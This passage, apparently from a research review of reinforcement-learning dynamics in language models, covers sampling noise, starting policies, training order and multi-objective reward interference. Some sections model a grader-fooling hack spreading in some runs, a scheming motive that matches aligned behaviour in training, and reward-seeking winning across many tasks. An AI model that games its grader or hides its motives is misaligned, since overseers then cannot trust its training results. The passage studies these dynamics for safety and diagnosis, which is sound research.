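That recovery may be too slow to help. In the example with the compromise answer, C's probability falls to about 0.0025, so 98 percent of groups of eight don't contain it. Under RLOO and GRPO, a group of eight identical scores produces no update, so the policy neither commits further nor recovers until a different score appears. Chung and colleagues likewise found that the plain gradient could stay near a poor policy for a long time.

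Once failures are rare, most groups contain only successes and don't change the split between the tied options A and B. At a failure rate of 0.0005, 99.6 percent of groups of eight contain only successes. The split therefore probably depends mostly on what happens while failures are still common.

Geodesic simulated this with RLOO on three options, two of which were tied for best and equally likely at the start. These two would have stayed equally likely with exact gradients, but because the gradients were estimated from samples, different runs ended with very different mixtures. Runs differed less with larger groups and a lower learning rate, which bring the updates closer to the exact gradient.

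A second simulation gave the options unequal rewards. A faithful attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80 percent of the tasks. A hack that fools the grader always earns 1, and failure earns nothing. With exact gradients, a policy that started with few hacks learned the faithful solution first and would have moved to the hack only with much more training. When gradients were estimated from samples, some runs from the same starting policy found the hack early and learned it within the same number of steps. A starting policy that looks safe under exact gradients is safe only with some probability under sampling, and estimating that probability takes repeated runs.

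### Motives that the reward cannot distinguish

A grader scores what a model does, whereas several motives can produce the same action. Geodesic models this by giving each motive z a probability w_z and a fixed rule for choosing actions. If r_z is the average reward that motive z earns in training, the total is

J = Σ w_z r_z.

This has the same form as the expected reward of a policy over options. If a softmax produces the probabilities w_z, then every result about options also applies to motives. Two motives that lead to the same actions on the training tasks earn the same reward, so under the plain gradient the one that starts more common keeps gaining.

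Geodesic's example has an ineffective motive that usually fails, an aligned motive that usually succeeds, and a misaligned motive that acts like the aligned one in training but fails on other tasks. Three simulated runs started with the same low success rate but different splits between the aligned and misaligned motives. Their training curves were identical, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive did well outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues use the same mathematics for mixtures of conditional policies and have built language models that approximate them.

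The conclusion depends on the motives earning almost exactly the same reward, and Geodesic points out that they may not. A scheming motive, which produces good behaviour only as a means to some other end, might sometimes lead to a defection during training. It would then earn slightly less reward than an honest motive, so the honest motive could win even from a much lower starting probability.

A small difference in reward matters more the longer training runs. Suppose failures have disappeared, and an honest motive with a probability of 10 percent has a reward 0.01 higher than a scheming motive with the other 90 percent. The honest motive takes about 660 time units to reach a probability of one half under the plain gradient, and about 220 under an exponential tilt. In a much shorter run, the two motives behave as if their rewards were equal.

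The model also assumes that each output comes from one motive and that training changes only how common the motives are. In a real network, training could change what a motive leads to, merge two motives, or create a new one. Geodesic describes its models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

### Varied tasks and general motives

Training on many tasks can help a rare motive if the motive is useful on all of them. The blog post *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model of reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as a habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on that reasoning.

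In the model, every attempt at a task is either reward-seeking or relies on a local skill specific to that task. Each approach has its own success rate, and both rates can eventually reach the same maximum. An approach improves faster the more often the policy uses it. Reward-seeking becomes more likely when it succeeds more often than the local skill, and less likely when it succeeds less often. Progress on one task also carries over to similar tasks.

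On a single task, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher success rate than the local skill and spreading before that skill catches up, or by starting with the same success rate and improving much faster. If reward-seeking is rare at the start, the local skill usually has time to reach its maximum success rate, and reward-seeking then has no advantage.

The number of tasks also affects whether reward-seeking or local skills win. If all the tasks are equally similar to one another, the model behaves like a single task with faster learning, and the speed-up grows with the number of tasks. Reward-seeking gains more from each added task when it carries over between tasks better than local skills do. It can also win when it carries over only about as well, if it starts with a higher success rate.

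*Physics of RL* finds that the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win rises as its starting probability falls, along a roughly straight line on log-log axes. A simple estimate for the plain gradient gives the same kind of line. If a motive has a small starting probability p, a fixed advantage in success rate and full transfer across N tasks, it takes off after a time proportional to 1/(Np). To win, it must take off before the local skills catch up, which takes a fixed time if they don't transfer. The required N is therefore proportional to 1/p, so a motive ten times rarer needs ten times as many tasks. Under an exponential tilt, the required N would grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, so this prediction also depends on the update rule.

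The result held in simulations where tasks differed in similarity, difficulty and learning speed, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills. The result depends mostly on those two conditions, and no one has measured either in a large training run. The model also assumes that improving a local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts, which *Physics of RL* concedes is probably unrealistic. A policy that reasons about its grader still has to solve the task. If local skills did help reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily.

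One commenter on the post objected that the model leaves out the resources needed to learn and use each skill. A general approach could win because it needs fewer resources than many separate skills, or lose because it adds reasoning that a good local skill makes unnecessary.

The equations apply to other motives as well as reward-seeking. Training would also favour a rare habit of working out what the user wants, if that habit raised success rates across many tasks. When two general motives help equally, varied tasks give neither an advantage, and under the plain gradient the one that was more common at the start keeps its lead.

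## Experiments on starting policies and training order

Experimenters need to know what a starting policy contains to test how much it determines what a model learns. This is hard to know for an ordinary language model, so several groups have built their own starting policies.

### Mixtures with known proportions

Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned language models to behave as mixtures of named policies. The simplest mixture has two policies, Alice and Bob, and every prompt is a multiple-choice question preceded by the label A or B. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the policy's name, so it is easy to count how often each policy appears.

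The experiment started from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,500 replies, half from each policy. The fine-tuned model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. On average over five seeds, Alice's share of replies rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero. The two sets of questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the ability to answer B questions. When the training used B questions instead, the model came to favor Bob.

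These accuracies count only the model's most probable answer, so they exaggerate small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy on A questions doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as we would expect when Alice's share doubles. The drop to zero on the untrained label also occurred with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The drop was less complete when the policies differed in reasoning language rather than name.

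A larger version has six labels and twenty policies, each of which answers on three labels and refuses on the rest. Training on A, D and F questions raised the share of the policy that answers on exactly those three labels to 1. Ten of the twenty policies earn the full reward on any single label, so they would have tied if the model had learned each label separately. One policy won only because the choice of policy carried over from one label to another.

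Unlike these two mixtures, a third experiment gave one policy a head start. Each question carries a year, and the three policies answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. Barzdukas and colleagues split the fine-tuning replies 80, 15 and 5 percent among the three. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions then raised the share of the 2025 policy to 81 percent, and a further round on 2026 questions raised the share of the 2026 policy to 96 percent. The 2026 policy started that second round with a share of at most 19 percent, but it became dominant because it was the only one that earned any reward.

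The first round also tests the tied-options theorem, because the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward on 2025 questions. The fine-tuning replies favoured the 2025 policy by 3 to 1, and after training the ratio was at least 81 to 19, or 4.3 to 1. The theorem predicts such an increase, whereas an exponential tilt would have left the ratio unchanged. But the fine-tuned model may not have started at exactly 3 to 1, and the increase is small enough to be noise. A proper test would vary the starting ratio between tied policies, which none of these experiments did.

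The theory also fits the experiment partly because of how the experiment was designed. The model first writes a name and then behaves accordingly, so its choice is nearly a softmax over a few options. Most natural tendencies in a language model aren't controlled by a single explicit choice like this.

### Goals learned one after another

Training in stages is another way to control the starting policy, because each stage starts from the policy the previous one produced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and each move that did not reach it received a penalty of 0.1. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that clips its updates much as GRPO does.

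Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal. They trained another 96 on one goal and then a second, for three million steps each. After training, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 276 pairs of objects, each tested in 100 mazes, included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek.

The agents had consistent preferences between such objects, although nothing in training required this. If each object has a score, and the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other, then scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs should predict the rest. The fitted scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

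Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first goal, even those that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, but the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this inhibition to gradient starvation.

However, the second stage did little to train the first goal out of these agents. The old object was absent from the new mazes, so keeping that goal did not reduce an agent's reward.

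### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent variables, w, that change during a simulated version of training. Each object has a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

v(φ) = φ · S w,

where S is a matrix that all the agents share. S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects the others. When the maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

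exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1).

The 1 stands for running out of time without reaching either object.

For a goal on its own, this probability is p = σ(v). The model simulates training by gradient ascent on

J = p + τ · h(p),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of reaching or missing the goal. The entropy term keeps p below 1, to represent agents that never become perfect. Differentiating gives

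∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The same factor p(1 − p) slowed learning in the two-context bandit. All the updates in a stage point along Sᵀφ, and they stop when v reaches 1/τ.

The latent variables for which v equals 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. If a stage runs to convergence, it moves w straight to the nearest point on that hyperplane:

w_new = w + (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² · Sᵀφ.

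This is a projection, and a second stage projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane.

A small example shows how this produces both persistence and inhibition. Suppose S is the identity matrix, τ is 1 and all values start at zero. Each stage then raises the value of its goal to 1 and divides the increase equally between colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
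| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the red diamond already has a value of 0.5 when its stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the remaining 0.5 in equal parts to the color and the shape, so red rises to 0.75 and the diamond shape gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. The cross shape keeps its 0.5, so the agent now values a red cross at 1.25 and a red diamond at 1. It therefore prefers its first goal to the one it has just been trained on.

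If the goals shared no features, the second stage would not change the first goal's values, and the training order would not matter. If the first goal appears in the second-stage mazes without a reward, the gradient has an extra term along −Sᵀφ for that object, which also tends to lower the value learned in the first stage.

To test the model, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with such distractor objects, bringing the total to 298 agents. They fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w, which together have 57 free parameters. The table gives the average KL divergence between observed and predicted choices, so lower values are better.

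| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goal clearly matters, since leaving it out makes the predictions much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker. When Brown and Young tested the models on held-out agents, the model that ignored order was worse by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either result. This may be partly because half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with neither colour nor shape in common. Order makes more difference in the last column, and individual pairs of agents with reversed training orders sometimes ended up with quite different preferences.

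Even those differences could be partly luck, because each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. They do make averages more reliable, but not the results for individual agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 1,000 agents in a similar maze task and shows that retraining with a different seed can change which object an agent prefers. Those agents learned to detect the goal through one arbitrary colour channel of the image.

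### How rare a behaviour can be

Training can fail to favour a behaviour that earns more reward if the starting policy hardly ever produces it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare the behaviour must be for this to happen. In their text puzzles, a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, normally works 80 percent of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a different tool works. When the lock changes in 5 percent of games, a good strategy is to try the key twice and then switch.

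The experiments used small language models trained from scratch on nine million scripted games, which made it possible to set how often the models saw a player switch. The models were then trained using GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, with a reward for finishing within a step limit.

When the games included switching often enough, training improved decisions about when to switch, rather than simply strengthening the familiar action. The probability of switching after one failure, which was too early, fell from 22 to 10 percent. After two failures, it rose from 56 to 77 percent.

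The results changed when switches were rare in the training games. When models switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures in those games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. In the earlier example, the probability of the compromise answer also fell at first, even though that answer had the highest score.

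Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch on either all nine kinds of obstacle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Success on one obstacle evidently helped with the others. In one run, the probability of switching on one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though the model never switched on that obstacle during training.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict a run's chances from the starting policy. If one attempt at a problem succeeds through the new behaviour with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

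1 − (1 − q)^N.

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. The model had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance at about 35, and a 90% chance at about 80.

This explains why larger groups did worse when the total number of attempts was fixed. Suppose one problem in twenty requires the new behaviour, and 5 percent of attempts at such a problem succeed with it. We would then expect 256 successes in 102,400 attempts, whatever the group size. With groups of 4, these successes would be spread over about 237 groups, but with groups of 256, they would all fall in about 20 groups. In the experiments, the policy learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, but in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

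The exact-gradient theory cannot explain this difference. Subtracting the group average multiplies the expected gradient by (N − 1)/N, which makes it slightly larger for larger groups. The difference must come from sampling or from how the optimiser handles sampled gradients.

Runs could still learn rare behaviours with more attempts or further training. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when they had four to eight times as many attempts. Of 30 runs that had failed near the boundary, 21 succeeded after further training. Restarting from the original policy was less useful. One full-length run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight short runs produced at least one success for only 3 of 10 seeds.

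The threshold of 35 will not transfer directly to other models. It was two to three times as high with a lower learning rate, and about half again as high with a strong penalty on distance from the starting policy. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and all the experiments concerned one kind of behaviour. In all thirteen training setups, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, so this finding is probably more likely to hold for other models than the exact threshold.

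### Choosing between available strategies

When good strategies are already common, reinforcement learning can match each one to the problems it suits. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) showed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols replaced the numbers 0 to 10. Working forwards suited the half of the problems that asked for the result of a series of operations, and working backwards suited the half that gave the result and asked for the starting number.

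Some models were fine-tuned on forward solutions, some on backward solutions, and some on an equal mixture of the two, regardless of problem type. All of them were then trained with GRPO on longer problems.

| Strategies in fine-tuning | Accuracy before, 2–5 operations | Accuracy after, 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
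| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The mixed models learned to work forwards on the first type of problem and backwards on the second, although both types shared the same network. They did so even when 90 percent of the training problems suited forward reasoning.

This result is good evidence against the view that training simply amplifies whatever is most common overall. It is weaker evidence about rare strategies, because each strategy started with a probability of about one half on every problem. The single-strategy models never acquired the missing strategy, which is consistent with the puzzle results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran only three seeds per condition, but the gaps between conditions are large.

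The important difference between the arithmetic experiment and the Alice and Bob experiment is which problems appeared in training. Both types of arithmetic problem earned rewards, so training favored choosing a strategy for each. In the Alice and Bob experiment, B questions earned no reward during training on A questions, so nothing counteracted Alice spreading to both types.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes a worse outcome, in which a model loses its alternative strategies and then becomes less accurate. The paper treats two solutions as the same strategy if their gradients have a positive inner product and nearly the same inner products with the gradients of other solutions.

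In the simplest case, strategies affect each other only by competing for probability. If strategy a has a share ν_a of the probability and an advantage A_a, the plain gradient changes its share at the rate

dν_a/dt = ν_a · (ν_a A_a − Σ ν_b² A_b).

This has the form of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads when its fitness is above the population's average. Here the fitness is ν_a A_a, the product of probability and advantage that also appears in the logit formula.

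*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves more generally that, under GRPO and two of its variants, nearly all the probability on a given question is likely to be on one strategy after an initial period. The proof assumes that accuracy stays strictly between zero and one, and that the learning rate, clipping limit and response length differ by large factors. It does not identify which strategy this will be, so it cannot settle whether an early lead or a higher reward matters more.

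The accompanying experiments tested Qwen and Phi models on the AIME mathematics competition. Under five training methods, including two that penalised distance from a reference policy, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. The proposed explanation is that high accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and training eventually reduces the number below that minimum.

I expect concentration to be harmless, though, if the surviving strategy works. The mixed arithmetic models settled on one strategy for each type of problem, and their accuracy rose above 95 percent. Concentration becomes harmful when the surviving strategy is poor or spreads to questions it doesn't suit. In the AIME experiments, a method that elicited several strategies and balanced their progress avoided the collapse. That supports the explanation, but the method also changed the prompts, which could account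 for some of the benefit.

### Identical starts, different personas

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO in 60 runs. Every run started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, which makes the role of chance easier to see. The prompts were mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and the rating was used as the reward.

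The runs produced models that behaved very differently. Some wrote about human-like feelings or a love of the universe, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions identified themselves as something else, such as Llama-3 or the "Guardian Angel of China".

The request for a rating had two wordings, with 30 runs each, so the wording may explain some of the variety. Within each set of 30, the runs differed mainly through random sampling. The initial ratings also provided little signal for training. In a test before training, the model gave a single number for only 71 of 248 answers, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

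Self-rating probably magnified the effect of early luck. Training the model also changed its ratings, so two runs that drifted apart were soon being trained on different rewards. A fixed external grader would not add this feedback. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and notes that many trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims of consciousness hard to interpret.

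Another informal experiment had a more predictable result. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes training two models not to identify themselves as language models, with no reward for any particular alternative. Most runs of Mistral 7B arrived at the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range, mostly working-class people from rural America. If many personas satisfied the reward equally well, one of them could have been likely enough under the starting model for most runs to converge on it.

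### Weighing start, reward and chance

The experiments support reward most strongly as the deciding factor, provided that the better behaviour succeeds often enough during training. The 2026 policy overcame a large deficit because the alternatives earned no reward, and the arithmetic models stopped splitting evenly between strategies once one strategy worked better on each type of problem. None of these experiments tracked a slightly better behaviour with a much lower starting probability over a long run, which is the case where theory predicts the longest delays.

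The starting policy therefore seems to limit what training can find more than it fixes the final goal. This limit depends on the length of the run as well as the starting probability, since the puzzle models learned the rare switch when given a larger training budget. To predict whether a desirable behaviour will survive, a developer should estimate how many groups will contain a success from it, not just whether the model can produce it. The maze results suggest that the starting policy also has a separate effect, in which an old preference can last because later training never tests it.

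Chance matters most when the expected number of successes is near the threshold or when the alternatives earn nearly the same reward. In either case, the result of one run does not reliably predict the result of the next. There is still too little evidence to quantify the three influences in a large language model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make particular traits more common, which could help separate the effect of reward from the other two.

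## Detecting domination in a language model run

The total reward can rise even when some objectives do not. To check for this, a developer can start with the training logs and move on to measurements that take more work, ending with a separate gradient for each objective. Lu and Jiang made nearly all of these measurements on one family of experiments, so their results show where the measurements disagree.

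The nine trained language models come from the Qwen, SmolLM, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral families. Four have 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and five have 7 to 8 billion. The six datasets cover competition mathematics (MATH-500), grade-school word problems (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), short Python programs (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and news summaries (XSum). Each dataset has a reward for the task itself and one or two others, such as conciseness. Simple rules compute every reward except harmlessness, which comes from a toxicity classifier.

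The experiments compared nine ways of combining the objectives. Five work on the rewards: equal weights, dynamic reward weighting, a Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and PAMA. The other four work on the gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. Most runs used a version of REINFORCE without clipping.

### Separate curves for every objective and every run

The easiest check is to plot each objective separately on prompts the model doesn't train on. It also helps to plot the raw quantity behind each reward, because a reward can fall even when the behavior it is meant to encourage improves. In these experiments, the conciseness reward is 1 if an answer is shorter than the average of all training answers so far, and 0 otherwise. Before the first step there is no average, so every answer scores 1. In equal-weight runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with MATH-500, the conciseness score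 fell from 1.000 to 0.969 while the average answer shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

An average over several runs can also hide a collapse in some of them. With one setting on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, three runs had a mean accuracy of 0.160 at step 210, with a standard deviation of 0.277. Since accuracy can't be negative, two runs must have been at about zero and the third at about 0.48. By the end of the full runs, the mean was 0.401 and the standard deviation 0.126, so both collapsed runs had recovered to at least 0.25. If training had stopped at step 210, the collapse would have looked permanent.

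### Comparing each objective with its own peak

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.50, then fell to 0.36 by the end of the run. That is still a large gain over the start, but the model lost more than a quarter of its peak accuracy.

Lu and Jiang therefore define interference by the fall from the peak. (This is a looser use of the word than a negative inner product between gradients, because it describes only what happened to the curves.) An objective suffers interference if

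- it falls from its peak by more than 15 percent of its observed range, and by more than a noise floor based on the typical change between evaluations, and
- at least one other objective improves after that peak.

They applied this criterion to 30 REINFORCE runs on MATH-500, covering three small models and ten methods: the nine above and their own reweighting method, COVER. Nineteen runs met it, and accuracy was the objective that fell in each. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. The other used equal weights on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where most of the other methods improved all three objectives.

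GRPO gave the same pattern across models. The paper's total is 21 of 30 runs, although its counts for the individual models add up to 20.

The two larger falls outside mathematics show how an easy reward can take over:

- On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.
- On XSum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage, the share of the reference summary that the model's summary recovers, collapsed from 0.241 to 0.054. Faithfulness, the share of the model's summary that matches the reference, rose from 0.155 to about 0.79.

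The definitions explain the XSum result. If a summary has four words and three of them match a twenty-word reference in the right order, it scores 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.15 for coverage. Very short summaries therefore score well on two of the three rewards.

The problem also occurred in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

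One weakness of this criterion is that the peak is the highest of many noisy evaluations, so it tends to overstate the model's best true accuracy. The MATH-500 test set contains only 100 problems, which makes each evaluation noisy, and a run of 315 steps with an evaluation every five steps has 63 evaluations that could be high by chance. If each evaluation had an independent random error of 0.025, a model whose true accuracy never changed would appear to fall by about 0.06 from its peak. Averaging neighbouring evaluations before finding the peak would reduce this error.

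The criterion can also flag runs where almost nothing changed, because the 15 percent is relative to the objective's own range. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, PAMA hardly changed the clarity or length of the answers, and accuracy fell by only 0.04, but the run still counts as interference.

### Training each objective alone

Accuracy could also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable even with a single reward. Training on each objective alone tests this explanation. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500, averaged over three seeds.

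| Rewards used | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Final accuracy | Accuracy's fall from peak | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.416 | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.465 | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward, about what evaluation noise might produce, and by 0.141 with all three rewards. Lu and Jiang conclude that most of the fall comes from training on the objectives together, and the accuracy-only control supports this well. A smaller share of the update for accuracy could explain why it rose more slowly or peaked lower in the joint runs, but wouldn't by itself make it fall.

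In the clarity-only runs, accuracy averaged 0.416 early in training even though the model received no reward for correct answers. The clarity reward helped accuracy at first because it requires a final answer inside a box, which is where the accuracy grader looks for it. The base model could apparently solve many of these problems already, and much of the early gain in accuracy came from learning to present an answer that the grader could read. Later in those runs, the answers grew to 1,020 tokens and accuracy dropped to 0.134.

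Single-objective controls do not show which of the other rewards caused the damage. To find out, a developer would need to leave out one reward at a time, for example by training on accuracy and clarity without conciseness. Here the answer lengths suggest that conciseness was responsible, since training on accuracy alone produced answers of 505 tokens and the joint runs produced answers of 113. The clarity reward seems to have been nearly unnecessary, since training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 0.893.

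The control for each objective requires at least one extra run, and more if results vary between seeds. For a large model, a developer may be able to run only the control for the objective that matters most.

### Covariance with the score

A check based on the covariance law takes much less compute, because every training step already produces the rewards it needs. Lu and Jiang report each reward's average within-prompt covariance with the scalarised score, and the fraction of prompts on which that covariance was negative. The table shows some of their results under equal weights.

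| Objective | Mean covariance × 100 | Prompts with negative covariance | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 1.44 | 0% | +0.77 |
| XSum faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.1% | +0.64 |
| IFEval helpfulness | 0.03 | 42% | −0.04 |
| MBPP pass rate | 0.81 | 0% | −0.14 |
| XSum coverage | 0.04 | 1.9% | −0.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | −0.01 | 29% | +0.33 |

The clearest success is helpfulness on IFEval. It had by far the most prompts with negative covariance, and it was the only objective there to decline apart from conciseness, which starts at its maximum. The two rewards conflict by design, because helpfulness is a word count capped at 150 and conciseness favours shorter answers.

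But this is weaker evidence for the law than it looks. The law concerns the average covariance, which was slightly positive for IFEval helpfulness, so it predicts a small rise. Helpfulness instead fell by 0.04, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.03 over three seeds. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness nearly doubled even though its average covariance was slightly negative.

The check missed the most damaging declines. The average covariance was positive for the MBPP pass rate and for XSum coverage. On MATH-500, fewer than 1 percent of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, but accuracy still fell from its peak.

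A large fraction of prompts with negative covariance may mean only that the reward is unrelated to the score, since sampling error makes the estimate negative about half the time when the true covariance is zero. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed at 0.999 throughout, even though its covariance was negative on 44 percent of prompts. With a reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as accuracy, the fraction can be near zero even when many prompts contain no information about the reward. If the sampled answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, the covariance is exactly zero, and the prompt doesn't count as negative.

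The size of the covariance is more useful. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps, and its covariance averaged 0.057 over those steps and 0.009 afterwards. A shrinking covariance was a sign that the objective had stopped improving quickly, but a developer cannot tell from it whether the objective has levelled off near its maximum or is about to decline.

These comparisons are also a rough test of the law, because they compare the average covariance over the whole run with the total change in performance. A fairer test would compare the covariance in each short interval with the change in the objective over the next interval. It would also measure the objective on training prompts, since the covariances come from those prompts but the performance figures come from test prompts. If accuracy fell only on the test set, the model might have learned something about its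 300 training problems that did not carry over.

Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to the law being local, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the average covariance stays positive, a series of small exponential tilts would raise accuracy on the training prompts at every step. Another possible cause is that the model learns brevity on easy problems and carries it over to harder ones. On an easy problem every sampled answer is correct, and on a hard one every answer may be wrong. In both cases accuracy doesn't vary, so conciseness alone determines the update. The covariance isn't negative on either kind of prompt, but the tendency to answer briefly could still spread through the shared parameters to problems that the model can solve only with more working.

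Logging the covariance between each pair of rewards, such as accuracy and conciseness, also helps show which rewards conflict. Accuracy's covariance with the score can hide a conflict, because it includes accuracy's own variance, which is never negative.

### Gradient cosines and lengths

Measuring each objective's gradient should reveal interference between prompts, which the covariances leave out. This takes one backward pass per objective, but a developer can do it every hundred steps or so.

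Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between objectives' gradients throughout training on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero as training went on. Multi-task learning research usually counts a negative cosine as a conflict, so by that standard these objectives did not conflict. Yet accuracy fell in many of the same experiments.

With exact gradients and small plain gradient steps, an objective can't fall unless its gradient has a negative cosine with at least one other objective's gradient. If that cosine is −0.05 for accuracy, the other gradient, after weighting, would have to be more than 20 times as long as accuracy's to make accuracy fall. When some cosines are negative, a plot of cosines without the gradient lengths therefore isn't enough to rule out a fall.

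Sampling error could also explain the mismatch. Each measured gradient is the true gradient plus noise, and in a model with billions of parameters, independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the noise in each gradient is three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 will appear as about −0.05.

Using the same batch for both gradients introduces a different error. Suppose the batch has N answers, where answer i has the gradient v_i = ∇log π(y_i) and advantages a_i and b_i for the two objectives. The inner product of the two measured gradients is

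(1/N²) · ( Σ a_i b_i ‖v_i‖² + Σ a_i b_j ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of different answers. The first sum compares each answer with itself. Its sign depends mostly on whether the two rewards tend to go together, which the covariances already show. Only the second sum measures how learning from one answer affects the others. Taking the two gradients from separate batches removes the first sum and leaves an unbiased estimate of the true inner product. The same method works for a gradient's squared length.

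With an optimiser such as AdamW, it is better to use the actual change in the parameters, Δθ, than the cosines. To first order, the step changes objective k by ⟨g_k, Δθ⟩. If g_k comes from held-out prompts, this number predicts the change in the curve the developer cares about. Comparing the sum of these predictions over many steps with the observed change would also show how much of a decline first-order effects can explain. To test whether brevity spreads from easy problems to harder ones, a developer could calculate the conciseness gradient on problems the model always solves and the accuracy gradient on problems it sometimes solves.

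### Why some models suffer more than others

None of these checks explains why the same training procedure harmed accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models and mostly spared it on Qwen3. Lu and Jiang look for an answer in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For a given prompt, write J for the average score and J* for the highest possible average score. The condition is

½‖∇J‖² ≥ μ · (J* − J), for some μ > 0.

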